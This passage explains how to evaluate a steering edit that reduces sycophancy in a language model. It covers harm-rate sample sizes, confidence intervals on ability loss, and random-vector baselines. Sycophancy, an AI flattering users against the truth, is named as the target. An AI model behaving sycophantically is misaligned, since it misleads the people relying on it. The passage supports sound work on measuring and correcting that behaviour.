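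For toxicity, the team needs a sample large enough to detect a change in a low rate. For misinformation, it should score whether answers are informative as well as true. If the model gives no harmful replies to 300 messages about self-harm, the true rate could still be about 1%, which is too high for a widely used chatbot. The team would need to test more messages, including indirect ones, and have people check that supportive replies haven't become worse.

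**General ability and coherence.** Written solutions and long replies reveal damage that multiple-choice tests can miss. If the edit switches a tenth of the maths answers from right to wrong or wrong to right, the interval extends about 1.7 points either side of the measured loss. The loss in the example could therefore be as high as 2.3 points, and the edit passes.

**Random directions.** For comparison, *Don't Blame The Preferences* added random vectors nearly perpendicular to the sycophancy direction, at the same strength. With 20 such vectors, a sycophancy vector no better than random would beat them all only one time in 21. Running the random vectors through the test on true statements as well would show how much of any loss comes from disturbing the activations at all.

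An edit that passes can go through the before-and-after pipeline, with prompts from its intended product. If it fails at any step, the team can try a smaller coefficient or a gate but must repeat every test on new questions, because the old ones influenced the design.
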